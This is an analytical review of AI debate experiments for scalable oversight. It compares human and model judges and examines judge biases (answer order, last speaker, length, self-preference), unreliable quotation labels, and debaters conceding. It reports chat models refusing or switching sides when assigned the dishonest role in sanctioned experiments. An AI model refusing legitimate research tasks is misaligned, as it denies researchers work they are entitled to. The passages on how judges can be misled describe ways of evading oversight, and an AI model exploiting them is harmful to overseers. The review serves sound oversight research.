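Most debate experiments use a model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent more than a thousand hours on 200 questions. Results with model judges apply directly if developers plan to use a model as the overseer. If the overseer will be a person, those results are useful only to the extent that people would judge the same debates about as well.

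Three studies tested both human and model judges, and their results seem to conflict. On questions about stories the judges could not read, people were more accurate than models. On claims about science and technology, debate helped people but not most models. On claims about COVID-19, models that role-played particular people did better than those people.

### People and GPT-4-Turbo on hidden stories

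In the main test by Khan and colleagues, people did better than GPT-4-Turbo under every condition.

| Condition | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

The three conditions rank in the same order for both kinds of judge. Debate adds 28 points over no help for both, though the exact match is partly luck because the unaided human score is so uncertain. The results differ most on consultancy, where GPT-4-Turbo tended to side with the lone adviser. A researcher who had used only the model judge would have correctly concluded that debate was the better protocol, but would have put its lead over consultancy at 22 points instead of 10.

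Unlike GPT-4-Turbo, the people in this test had weeks of practice, and the researchers had kept only the best of those they recruited. When GPT-4-Turbo saw four example debates with the correct answers before judging, its accuracy rose by about 6 points, half of its 12-point gap with the human judges. Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training on the correct answers alone brought it level with Claude 2.1, a stronger judge. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. Lack of practice probably explains some of the gap between people and models.

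### Claims about science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept the responses of 507. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction.

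Each person first said whether they believed a general claim, such as that scientists have achieved controlled fusion in a laboratory. They then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for checking quotations. Each person saw only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

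Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. This change is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028 after correction for the study's many tests, about .003 without it). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

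The human judges' accuracy started below 50% because of the experiment's design. The researchers wanted about equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs, and they wrote each false statement to fit the false belief. Judges with the false belief chose correctly only 20% of the time at first.

Low initial accuracy also makes a gain easier. Because more initial answers were wrong than right, people who switched at random would mostly have moved to the right answer. Of the 23 people who switched, we would expect 13 or 14 to go from wrong to right by chance. Chance alone would produce 19 or more less than 2% of the time, so the debates did inform people, but part of the 16-point rise probably comes from the low initial accuracy.

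Adding the people who read the same kind of debate on their own before joining a group discussion gives a better estimate. The study's counts give a combined total of 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The 95% interval for this gain is about 5 to 16 points.

### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions. They asked 89 people about one statement pair, showed them a debate on it, and then asked about a different pair on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

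This is weak evidence. The study compared the second score with 50% and found p = 1.0 after correction. The uncorrected p-value for 52 right answers out of 89 (58.4%) is about .14. The conclusion rests mainly on that score being close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the same question twice. But the interval for the difference between those scores runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have mostly disappeared without the study detecting it. Also, nobody in this condition answered the second question before the debate, so there is no starting score to compare with.

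### Did the models have less room to improve?

The same study tested five proprietary models. Without any instructions about what to believe, they already chose correctly 85% to 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this could be due to chance (p = .068).

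The paper's title suggests that models are worse than people at correcting themselves. We can check this by separating two effects of debate on a judge, correcting wrong answers and talking the judge out of right ones. The table gives both, calculated from the study's results.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
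| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Together, the five models corrected 37% of their wrong answers, about the same share as the human judges. They abandoned 5% of their right answers, compared with 11% for the human judges. On these figures, the models used the debates at least as well as people did. Their scores hardly rose because most of their answers were already right, so they had few mistakes to correct and many right answers they could abandon.

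If a group of people started at 85% accuracy and switched answers at the same rates as the 92 participants, they would correct 35% of their wrong answers, gaining about 5 points, and abandon 11% of their right answers, losing about 9 points. Their accuracy would end near 81%. At those rates, debate raises accuracy only for judges who start below about 77%.

This calculation is limited because people who know more would probably change their minds less often, and the models' counts of wrong answers are small. Each debate also appears twice, with the arguments in a different order, so the verdicts are not independent. No domain expert checked the statements, so some of the models' apparent mistakes could be errors in the answer key. Still, comparing 41.3% with 85% can't show that people are better judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models' high start left them little room to improve.

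The title fits the weakest models better. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, three small open-weight models, started between 68% and 74%, which left room to improve, but fell to between 47.5% and 63%. Only Gemma's drop was significant. Much of the decline across the three models came from debates that presented the argument for the correct statement second, so a bias towards the first argument explains part of it.

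### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the difference in starting points by giving each model a general belief in its instructions, true in half the runs and false in the other half. This brought the five company models down to between 50% and 54% before the debate. GPT-4o then gained 7 points (p = .022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 (p < .001). The other three changed by less than 2 points.

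This comparison is imperfect because a model told to believe something false is playing a role, while a person with a false belief really doesn't know the answer. The instructions also told the models to judge from their assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. After a debate, people with a false general belief corrected 36% of their wrong answers, while models with a false belief corrected between 4% and 26%. We can't tell whether the models corrected fewer because they judged the arguments poorly or because they stayed in character.

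### People and personas on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o judges the characteristics of real participants rather than a single assigned belief. They first recruited people with opposite views of the pandemic. Half accepted the scientific consensus, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that surgical masks block the virus better than homemade cloth ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited web pages, some reliable and some not, which the judges could not open.

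In 448 debates, human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers chose as debate judges the 51 people who had engaged most thoughtfully out of the 68 who had already done the consultancy task. These judges had also had more practice. The selection doesn't affect the 7-point rise within the debates.

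The researchers then made GPT-4o the judge and gave it a participant's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. With these personas, its accuracy after a debate was 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. Without a persona it scored 69.8%, almost exactly the same as people, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models with human personas could be more reliable overseers than people.

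These scores were measured after a debate, so they don't show how much of the models' accuracy came from the arguments. GPT-4o may have already known many of the answers, as the models in the 2026 study did. It was also judging debates between copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters.

Rahman and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's verdict on each claim with the verdict of the person who had judged it. After consultancies, giving the model personas to imitate the human judges raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debates, personas did not raise agreement, which was 67.9% without them and 66.1% with them. A persona that captured a skeptic's judgment should have raised agreement after debates too.

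Rahman and colleagues tested these agreement rates against 50%, but that baseline is too low. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent will agree on 58% of true-or-false claims (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With the persona's higher accuracy, the figure is about 61%. Observed agreement after debates was only 5 to 10 points higher than these levels. So although GPT-4o without a persona matched people's average accuracy, it often made different mistakes. It might be good enough to estimate how accurate people would be after a debate, but it would poorly predict which claims would fool them.

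### Confidence

An overseer can use judges' confidence to throw out doubtful verdicts and train a model only on the rest. When Khan and colleagues kept only human verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. In debates, the human judges were right more often than their confidence ratings implied, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts.

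However, the study measured confidence differently for people and for GPT-4-Turbo. People gave a rating from 5% to 95%, so they could not report near-certainty. For GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. In a chat model, this probability may be closer to 0% or 100% for reasons unrelated to how well the model judges.

People can also be overconfident, as they were in the COVID-19 study, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.335 with consultancy and 0.231 with debate, so debate improved their calibration. But they were right 70.1% of the time with debate, so they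 would have done better, scoring about 0.21, by reporting 70% for every claim.

In the 2026 study, people and models both rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate, people reported 68 on average and were right 58% of the time. Those who reported at least 85 were right 75% of the time. People's confidence rose from 57 to 73 after they talked to a consultant, but their accuracy did not improve.

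On the same scale, the five company models looked better calibrated than people. GPT-5.2 rated its confidence at 87 and was right 90% of the time, and the others' ratings were within about 6 points of their accuracy. But their ratings stayed high when their accuracy fell sharply. With a false belief in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rating of 80 after debates and was right 8% of the time. In one condition, Gemma-3-4B gave a rating of 94 and was right 28% of the time. The models may have looked well calibrated only because they tend to give high ratings and usually answer correctly.

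The underconfidence that Khan and colleagues found may not apply to people in general. Their judges had weeks of practice and could rely on verified quotations, while the judges in the other two studies had neither.

### Which comparison would settle it?

| | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could judges know the answer beforehand? | Rarely | Models usually, people less often | Often |
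| Human judges | 21, selected and practised | 92, one debate each | 51, selected, about 9 debates each |
| People after debate | 88% | 58% | 70% |
| Models after debate | 76% | 79–96% | 70%, or 77–79% with personas |

Model judges did better than human judges on questions they could have learned the answers to in training, and human judges did better when the answers were in a story the judges couldn't see. This suggests that much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what the judges knew rather than in how well they judge, but the studies also used different people, models and debaters.

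A decisive experiment would give people and models the same transcripts, on questions that neither can answer in advance. Questions about events after the models' training would work, because the debaters could receive relevant documents that the judges had not seen. Both groups would answer before and after reading the debate, and a control group would answer twice without reading anything, to show how many people change their minds anyway. Two people would judge each transcript, and a model would be a reasonable substitute for a person if it agreed with one about as often as another person did. Detecting a 10-point difference between people's and models' gains in accuracy would take nearly 400 independent verdicts from each.

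An easier first step would be to give current models the transcripts from Khan and colleagues' human test. If the models matched the human judges' 88% accuracy, the 12-point gap would be a weakness of GPT-4-Turbo rather than of model judges in general. Researchers would first have to check that the new models still score near 50% without the transcripts, because they may remember the stories.

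## Can biases in the judge produce a false result?

Model judges respond not only to the quality of the arguments but also to which answer comes first, who speaks last, how long an argument is, and possibly which model wrote it. Random mistakes average out as an experiment gets larger, but these biases don't, because they push verdicts in a consistent direction. They are most misleading when they are stronger under one protocol than another, since the difference then looks like an effect of the protocol.

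### Which answer comes first

Suppose a judge picks the first answer in a share *b* of cases, whatever the arguments, and is right 60% of the time in the rest, with or without a debate. Suppose also that *b* is 0.2 after a debate and 0.05 when the judge answers alone, perhaps because a long transcript is harder to weigh. If the correct answer always comes first, the judge's accuracy is *b* + 0.6(1 − *b*), which is 68% after a debate and 62% without one. The experiment would report a 6-point gain from debate, all of it due to the judge's bias toward the first answer.

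| Order of the answers | After a debate (*b* = 0.2) | Judge alone (*b* = 0.05) | Apparent effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always first | 68% | 62% | +6 points |
| Correct answer always second | 48% | 57% | −9 points |
| Random order | 58% | 59.5% | −1.5 points |

Randomizing the order removes the false gain, but the bias can still hide a real one. When the judge picks by position, it is right half the time, which pulls its overall accuracy towards 50%. If debate raised the judge's accuracy in the unbiased cases from 60% to 70%, the experiment would report a rise from 59.5% to 66%, a gain of 6.5 points instead of 10.

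The loss is smaller if the judge relies on position only when it has no opinion, because it would then have been guessing anyway. Khan and colleagues looked for this pattern by swapping the two answers and their arguments, expecting GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% whenever the swap changed its verdict. Its confidence fell on average in these cases, but in about a quarter of them it was more than 98% confident. Throwing out low-confidence verdicts would therefore not remove all the verdicts that depend on position.

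The bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo under every protocol, and Khan and colleagues suspect that weaker models resort to guessing. GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as the human judges, though less biased than people who saw no transcript. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained as a chat assistant, always picked answer A when the researchers tried to use it to measure confidence.

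To correct for this, they had the model judge every debate twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They wrote the debaters' prompts without the letters A and B or the opponent's name, so that they could swap the arguments without making the transcript incoherent. Judging both orders also measures the bias. In the example above, the judge scores 68% when the correct answer comes first and 48% when it comes second, and the 20-point difference is *b*.

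### Is a random order enough?

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the second judgement is worth making. They found no significant difference in average accuracy between using a single random order and using both orders, though using both slightly reduced variance. Judges still often favoured one position, more so in debate than under other protocols, but judging both orders did not change the average position they chose. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising the order is enough.

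This agrees with the arithmetic, since both methods have the same expected accuracy. With 128 questions and the biased judge from the example, the standard error is about 4.4 points with one random order and 3.9 with both, if the judge's other verdicts don't depend on the order. If the second order needs a newly generated debate, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' test, the money would be better spent on 128 new questions, which would lower the standard error to about 3.1 points. Khan and colleagues had few suitable questions and could reuse each transcript, so judging both orders made more sense for them.

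Kenton and colleagues also learned from the earlier team that its single-order runs had always put the correct answer first. This design produces the false gain in the example. The problem does not affect the 76% accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported for model judges, because their main runs used both orders. But anyone who copied their method and used only one order to save money would get a biased result unless they randomised it.

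The direction of the error in such a run is hard to predict. In the hidden-passage setting, a judge without a transcript can only guess, so it might rely more on answer order when it answers alone than after a debate. Suppose that when alone it picks the first answer in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest, and that after a debate it picks the first answer in 10% of cases and is right 76% of the time in the rest. If the correct answer always comes first, the scores are 70% and 78%, so the measured gain is 8 points when the true gain is 26.

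Kenton and colleagues found a stronger position bias in debate than when the judge answers alone, so with balanced orders the bias lowers accuracy more after a debate. A bias of 10% would lower the accuracy of a judge that is otherwise right 80% of the time by about 3 points. That could hide a small gain on closed tasks, where they found little or no benefit from debate, but it is much too small to hide a gain like those on QuALITY.

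There are few measurements of the bias in more recent judges, but researchers still guard against it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* swapped the arguments in each debate, so 100 pairs of statements produced 200 transcripts.

### Who has the last word

In most of these experiments, both debaters write at the same time in each round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker has an advantage because it reads the first speaker's argument before replying, and nobody can answer its final statement. The judge may add to this advantage by giving too much weight to whatever it read last.

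Swapping the arguments doesn't work here because the second speaker's replies refer to what the first speaker has just said. Researchers would have to run a new debate with the roles reversed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the advantage of speaking second on 145 questions of opinion, such as moral dilemmas. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. Each of the six pairings produced 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about half of them, and between 128 and 162 in 95% of such experiments. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than that.

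The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest and weakest debaters. The two models took turns speaking first, so if one nearly always won, the second speaker would win about half of the debates even with a biased judge. The exception is therefore weak evidence that the bias was absent from that pairing.

The size of the bias is uncertain because the two speakers differed in more than speaking order. One model chose which side to defend, and the other took the remaining side. Before choosing, the model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often switched sides to suit that judge. The real judge was not instructed to hold those views. If the model that chose also spoke first, the second speaker often got the side that the models preferred, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have preferred that side too.

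The judge had strong preferences between the sides. In the sequential debates, it chose the same side of a question about 86% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the second speaker had argued each side equally often, speaking order could have decided at most the other 14% of verdicts, and the second speaker could have won at most about 64% of debates. If the second speaker won more often than that, the side it argued must have contributed.

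The questions had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues could not measure how the bias affects accuracy. When experimenters assign the correct answer to the first or second speaker at random, the second speaker's advantage should act like a position bias and pull accuracy towards 50%. If the second speaker won regardless of the arguments in 10% of debates, a judge that was otherwise right 75% of the time would lose 2.5 points. An experiment with 128 questions would probably be too small to detect that loss, which may be why Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates.

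A judge's bias toward the second speaker could produce a large false result if the honest debater always spoke second. The simplest remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time. The team that ran the 2025 experiment did this in its 2026 study, citing the second-speaker advantage.

### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters with critique-and-refinement, in which one model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often but were much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was biased towards longer text.

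Khan and colleagues ran a tournament on 291 QuALITY questions, in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 aimed for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the word limit, and they concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

The tournament doesn't fully support that conclusion. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotations and more replies to its opponent, so a longer argument may deserve to win. To measure the bias alone, someone would have to lengthen arguments without adding evidence, for example by repeating points, and see whether the judge changed its verdict.

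A judge's bias toward longer arguments matters little when two copies of one model debate under the same length limit, because neither can write much more than the other. It can still distort comparisons between different debaters, because a wordy model may earn a higher rating than it deserves. The evidence that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges depends on those ratings, so inflated ratings would weaken it. The bias can also distort comparisons between debate and consultancy, because a debate has two speakers and may contain more text.

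Best-of-N sampling can amplify a bias toward length. If a debater writes 16 arguments and a model that favors long text picks the most persuasive, it will tend to pick a long one. Khan and colleagues therefore filtered arguments by length before selecting among them. They asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150, generating three candidates for every one they needed. If too few passed, they cut the overlong ones and marked them as truncated. They doubled these limits for consultants.

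Instructions alone would have controlled length less reliably than the filter. Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded the requested length by 70 words, and GPT-4-Turbo followed it more closely. Without the filter, some of the difference between these two debaters' ratings could have come from how well they obeyed the word limit.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted for a word limit, but gave consultants and debaters the same 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, a debate could contain 900 words of argument and a consultancy only 450. Some of debate's lead over consultancy in their experiment may therefore come from the amount of text. This is most plausible on the hidden-text tasks, where more words mean more room for quotations. On closed tasks, extra words from a consultant who is wrong half the time could just as easily have misled the judge. This problem doesn't affect their comparison between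 debate and a judge answering alone.

Length seems to matter less to human judges. In one pilot, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Human accuracy after finished debates varied by only about 6 points across all their GPT-4 experiments, so the difference in length probably changed it by a few points at most. Before that pilot, nine of 16 judges surveyed had said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge.

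### Judges and their own writing

A model may also favour its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models used as evaluators recognise and prefer their own output. This bias gives neither side an advantage in a debate between two copies of the same model. Most debate accuracy figures come from this design, so self-preference is unlikely to have inflated them.

Judge bias could affect the ratings of different debaters. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower Elo ratings than its general ability would suggest, and they speculated that judges may favour all models in their own family. All the other debaters in that comparison were Google models.

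Kenton and colleagues tested only one outside model, GPT-3.5, so they couldn't tell a biased judge from a poor debater. A tournament run by Khan and colleagues suggests that GPT-3.5 was a poor debater. Three models, none from Google, each judged the same 20 debaters, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters finished at or near the bottom with all three. But that tournament used multi-round debates on QuALITY questions only, whereas Kenton and colleagues used single-turn debates on several tasks, so it doesn't rule out some bias in their judge.

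Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges rated debaters built on their own model more highly. Claude 2.1 even ranked the debater that chose the best of 16 Claude 2.1 arguments seventh, while GPT-4-Turbo ranked it fourth. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked the strongest debater built on its own model 14th, while the other two judges ranked it 16th. This could be a slight self-preference, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weak judge whose verdicts split more evenly between debaters, so its rankings were noisier.

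Self-preference may affect consultancy more than debate. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo judged a consultant that was also GPT-4-Turbo. If the judge trusts its own style of writing, it will believe the consultant too readily, and there is no second argument in the same style to cancel the effect. This would lower accuracy in consultancy and widen debate's lead. The researchers did not test this, but it would be easy to check by having other models judge the same transcripts and seeing whether models unrelated to the consultant believe it less often.

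Debate researchers don't seem to have repeated the length or self-preference tests with newer judges. In the 2025 experiment on questions of opinion, Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts put o3 about 98 Elo points above Claude Sonnet 4 in simultaneous debates, so any bias toward its own model family was too weak to put a Claude model first. The judge could still have been biased, because o3 may have been a much better debater.

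### Quotations the judge should distrust

The program that checks debaters' quotations helps only if the judge uses its labels. Khan and colleagues tested whether the judge did so with their first judge prompts by altering transcripts from 150 questions, either removing the labels or relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered, so the judge was evidently ignoring the labels.

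A judge like this makes debate look worse than it is when the dishonest debater invents quotations, because it gives them as much weight as real ones. Khan and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt that explained the labels in more detail and reminded the judge of them while it reasoned. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when they relabelled the dishonest debater's quotations as unverified and low when they relabelled the honest debater's.

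The second result shows a drawback of the remedy. Changing only the labels on the honest debater's real quotations made the judge choose the wrong answer more often. If a judge follows the labels closely, its reliability depends on the accuracy of the program that assigns them.

In one debate published by Kenton and colleagues, the program that checked quotations mislabeled a fair one. The question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The dishonest debater quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms from the union of two other ducts, but replaced some words with an ellipsis. The program marked the quotation as unverified because it no longer matched the article exactly, although it kept the meaning. The label counted against the wrong answer in this case, but an honest debater who shortened a quotation the same way could lose a debate it deserved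 to win.

Researchers could check for this problem by counting how many of each side's unverified quotations are invented and how many are only abridged or slightly miscopied. If dishonest debaters mostly lost marks for careless copying, the judge's accuracy would partly measure how well debaters follow formatting rules.

### More judges

Taking a majority vote corrects some of a judge's errors but not others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by about 4 points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

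We would expect this difference if the judge's mistakes are partly random in debates and mostly systematic in consultancy. A majority vote removes mistakes that occur in one run and not in the next, but if the judge believes a dishonest consultant every time, every vote is wrong. Repeated votes also would not correct a judge that always favours the first answer, unless some votes used the opposite order.

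Voting helped human judges more. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human verdicts per question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge read a transcript of a different debate on the same question, so some of the gain may come from averaging out differences between debates rather than between judges.

A panel of different judges could also cancel out biases that its members don't share. In theoretical work from 2026, Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which cites this work, tested panels of three to seven judges. With confidence-weighted votes, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028).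 Panels of models did not improve significantly at any size.

Discussion within a panel could make matters worse. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Diversity therefore seems to matter more than the number of judges, but it helps only with biases the members don't share. If every model in a panel prefers longer arguments, the panel will too, and a word limit would help more than another judge.

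## Do the honest and the dishonest debater argue equally well?

Even an unbiased judge can produce a misleading score if one of the debaters argues badly. If the dishonest debater gives up, the judge finds the right answer without weighing any arguments, and the result counts as a success for debate. If the honest debater gets its facts wrong, the judge may have good reason to reject the correct answer. Researchers who use commercial chat models as debaters have encountered both problems.

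### What concessions do to the score

Suppose the dishonest debater concedes in 20% of debates, and the judge always picks the right answer in those debates. In the other 80%, the judge is right 60% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. If the judge is also right 60% of the time when it answers alone, the experiment shows an 8-point gain from debate, although the gain comes entirely from the concessions and not from the arguments.

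Concessions raise the score for consultancy too, but by a different amount. Suppose the judge is right in 80% of runs with an honest consultant and 40% with a dishonest one, an average of 60%. If the dishonest consultant concedes in 20% of its runs, the judge's accuracy with that consultant rises to 52% and the average to 66%. Debate, at 68%, would then appear to lead by 2 points.

Concessions can also make debate's real lead over consultancy look smaller. If judges would have scored 88% in debates without concessions, conceding 20% of them adds only 2.4 points, because judges would have made few errors in those debates anyway. The same concession rate adds 6 points to consultancy in the example above.

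Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to optimize debaters for Elo rating instead of judge accuracy. A prompt that makes the dishonest debater give up more often raises the judge's accuracy but lowers the debater's rating, because the debater loses more matches when it argues for the wrong answer.

Leaving out the debates with concessions doesn't solve the problem. Models presumably concede most often when the wrong answer is hardest to defend, so the remaining questions would be harder than average.

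### Why chat models concede

Training on human ratings tends to reward correct and honest answers, but a debate experiment needs one model to argue well for a false answer. When Khan and colleagues used exam questions such as those in MMLU, the debater assigned the wrong answer often conceded, or pointed out the errors it had introduced to reach that answer. Changing the prompt did not stop this, and small changes could make it worse. After they reworded part of the consultant's prompt, concessions affected an extra 3% of the questions.

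Telling a model that its answer is wrong, or that it should deceive the judge, makes it more likely to give up. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same prompt. Separate prompts could also produce differences in style that reveal which debater is lying. In real use, nobody would know which debater should get the dishonest prompt.

A model can also argue badly for a falsehood without conceding, which is harder to notice than a concession. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges far less often than human consultants did. The model may have lacked skill, or its training may have made it worse at this task in particular.

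Two debaters may also end up defending the same position while appearing to disagree. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers worried that Claude Opus 4.5, which its developer had trained to be truthful, would exploit ambiguous wording to do this. For example, a debater told to argue that a fusion experiment never sustained a reaction could argue only that no reaction lasted long enough to run a power station, and the honest debater could agree. The researchers therefore required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a broader true or false position on the topic.

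Other researchers ask the debaters for more effort. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) instructs each debater to argue for its assigned answer whether or not it thinks the answer is true, and warns that anything less than its best effort would invalidate the experiment. Such an instruction can reduce open refusals, but it can't give the model a skill it lacks.

### Non-programmers judging Python

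The clearest case of debaters failing to lie convincingly comes from two pilots at New York University, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. The team wanted a larger gap in expertise between debaters and judges than hiding a story from the judges provides, so they asked people who could not program to judge questions about code.

The researchers took working Python functions from two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. For each function, they chose an input with a known output and had GPT-4 invent a plausible wrong output. The judge saw the function, the input and both outputs, could search the web, and had to say which output was right.

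Each pilot used five judges who had already worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each judge judged two debates and two consultancies, all drawn from the same four questions, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies per pilot.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | HumanEval | APPS, interview level |
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
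| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability on the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
| The same, honest consultant | 84% | 65.6% |
| The same, dishonest consultant | 80% | 87.5% |
| Web searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Web searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

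GPT-4 Turbo argued in vague terms and ignored instructions to discuss particular lines and variables. In one example, a function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". The input was "Hello world", so the right output was 0. A consultant assigned the output 1 defended it as an abstract, metaphorical reading of the code, and the judge took this as a sign that the consultant had no evidence. In a debate over the same function, the dishonest debater argued for its opponent's answer in two of its turns. Another dishonest debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

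Both wrong verdicts after debates in the first pilot concerned one function, which looks like a program for converting numbers to another base. Such a program would convert 8 to 22 in base 3, but the function printed in the postmortem returns 222 because it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. A model that mistook it for the usual program could have defended 22 in good faith. If the experimenters also counted 22 as correct, the judges' two verdicts may have been right.

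For the second pilot, the team used harder questions because the judges had done so well in consultancy. They also gave the models a step-by-step record of what each program does. The dishonest side received a version that another copy of Claude 3 Opus had altered to support the wrong output. This barely improved the arguments, and one consultant told its judge that 14 is less than 5.

Claude 3 Opus refused to take the dishonest side if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed all such language. On easy questions, where the model usually knew the answer, it still often refused or switched to the correct side. It did this less often on harder questions, but the honest debater made many more mistakes on them.

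### An invalid test or a negative result?

Consultancy matched or beat debate in both pilots, but the postmortem doesn't count this against debate. The pilots were meant to resemble a future in which AI systems understand things that no human expert does and can exploit that advantage. In such a future, a judge with a single dishonest adviser should be easy to fool, so the team used consultancy partly to check the set-up. A consultancy score near 100% meant that the set-up had failed, because the models had no persuasive lie for an opponent to expose.

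The reported average probabilities are stronger evidence than the accuracies. In the second pilot, judges put an average probability of 65.6% on the correct answer with an honest consultant and 87.5% with a dishonest one. The overall average of 70% implies that eight consultants were honest and two were dishonest. Both judges who faced a dishonest consultant must have chosen correctly, since one wrong verdict would have put their average below 87.5%. The one wrong verdict in consultancy therefore came from a judge who didn't believe an honest consultant. Across both pilots, none of the seven dishonest consultants fooled a judge.

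The pilots are also too small to show that consultancy is better. Judges were right after 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. At least one judge worked through a program without help and reached the answer, so the gap in expertise was smaller than the team had planned.

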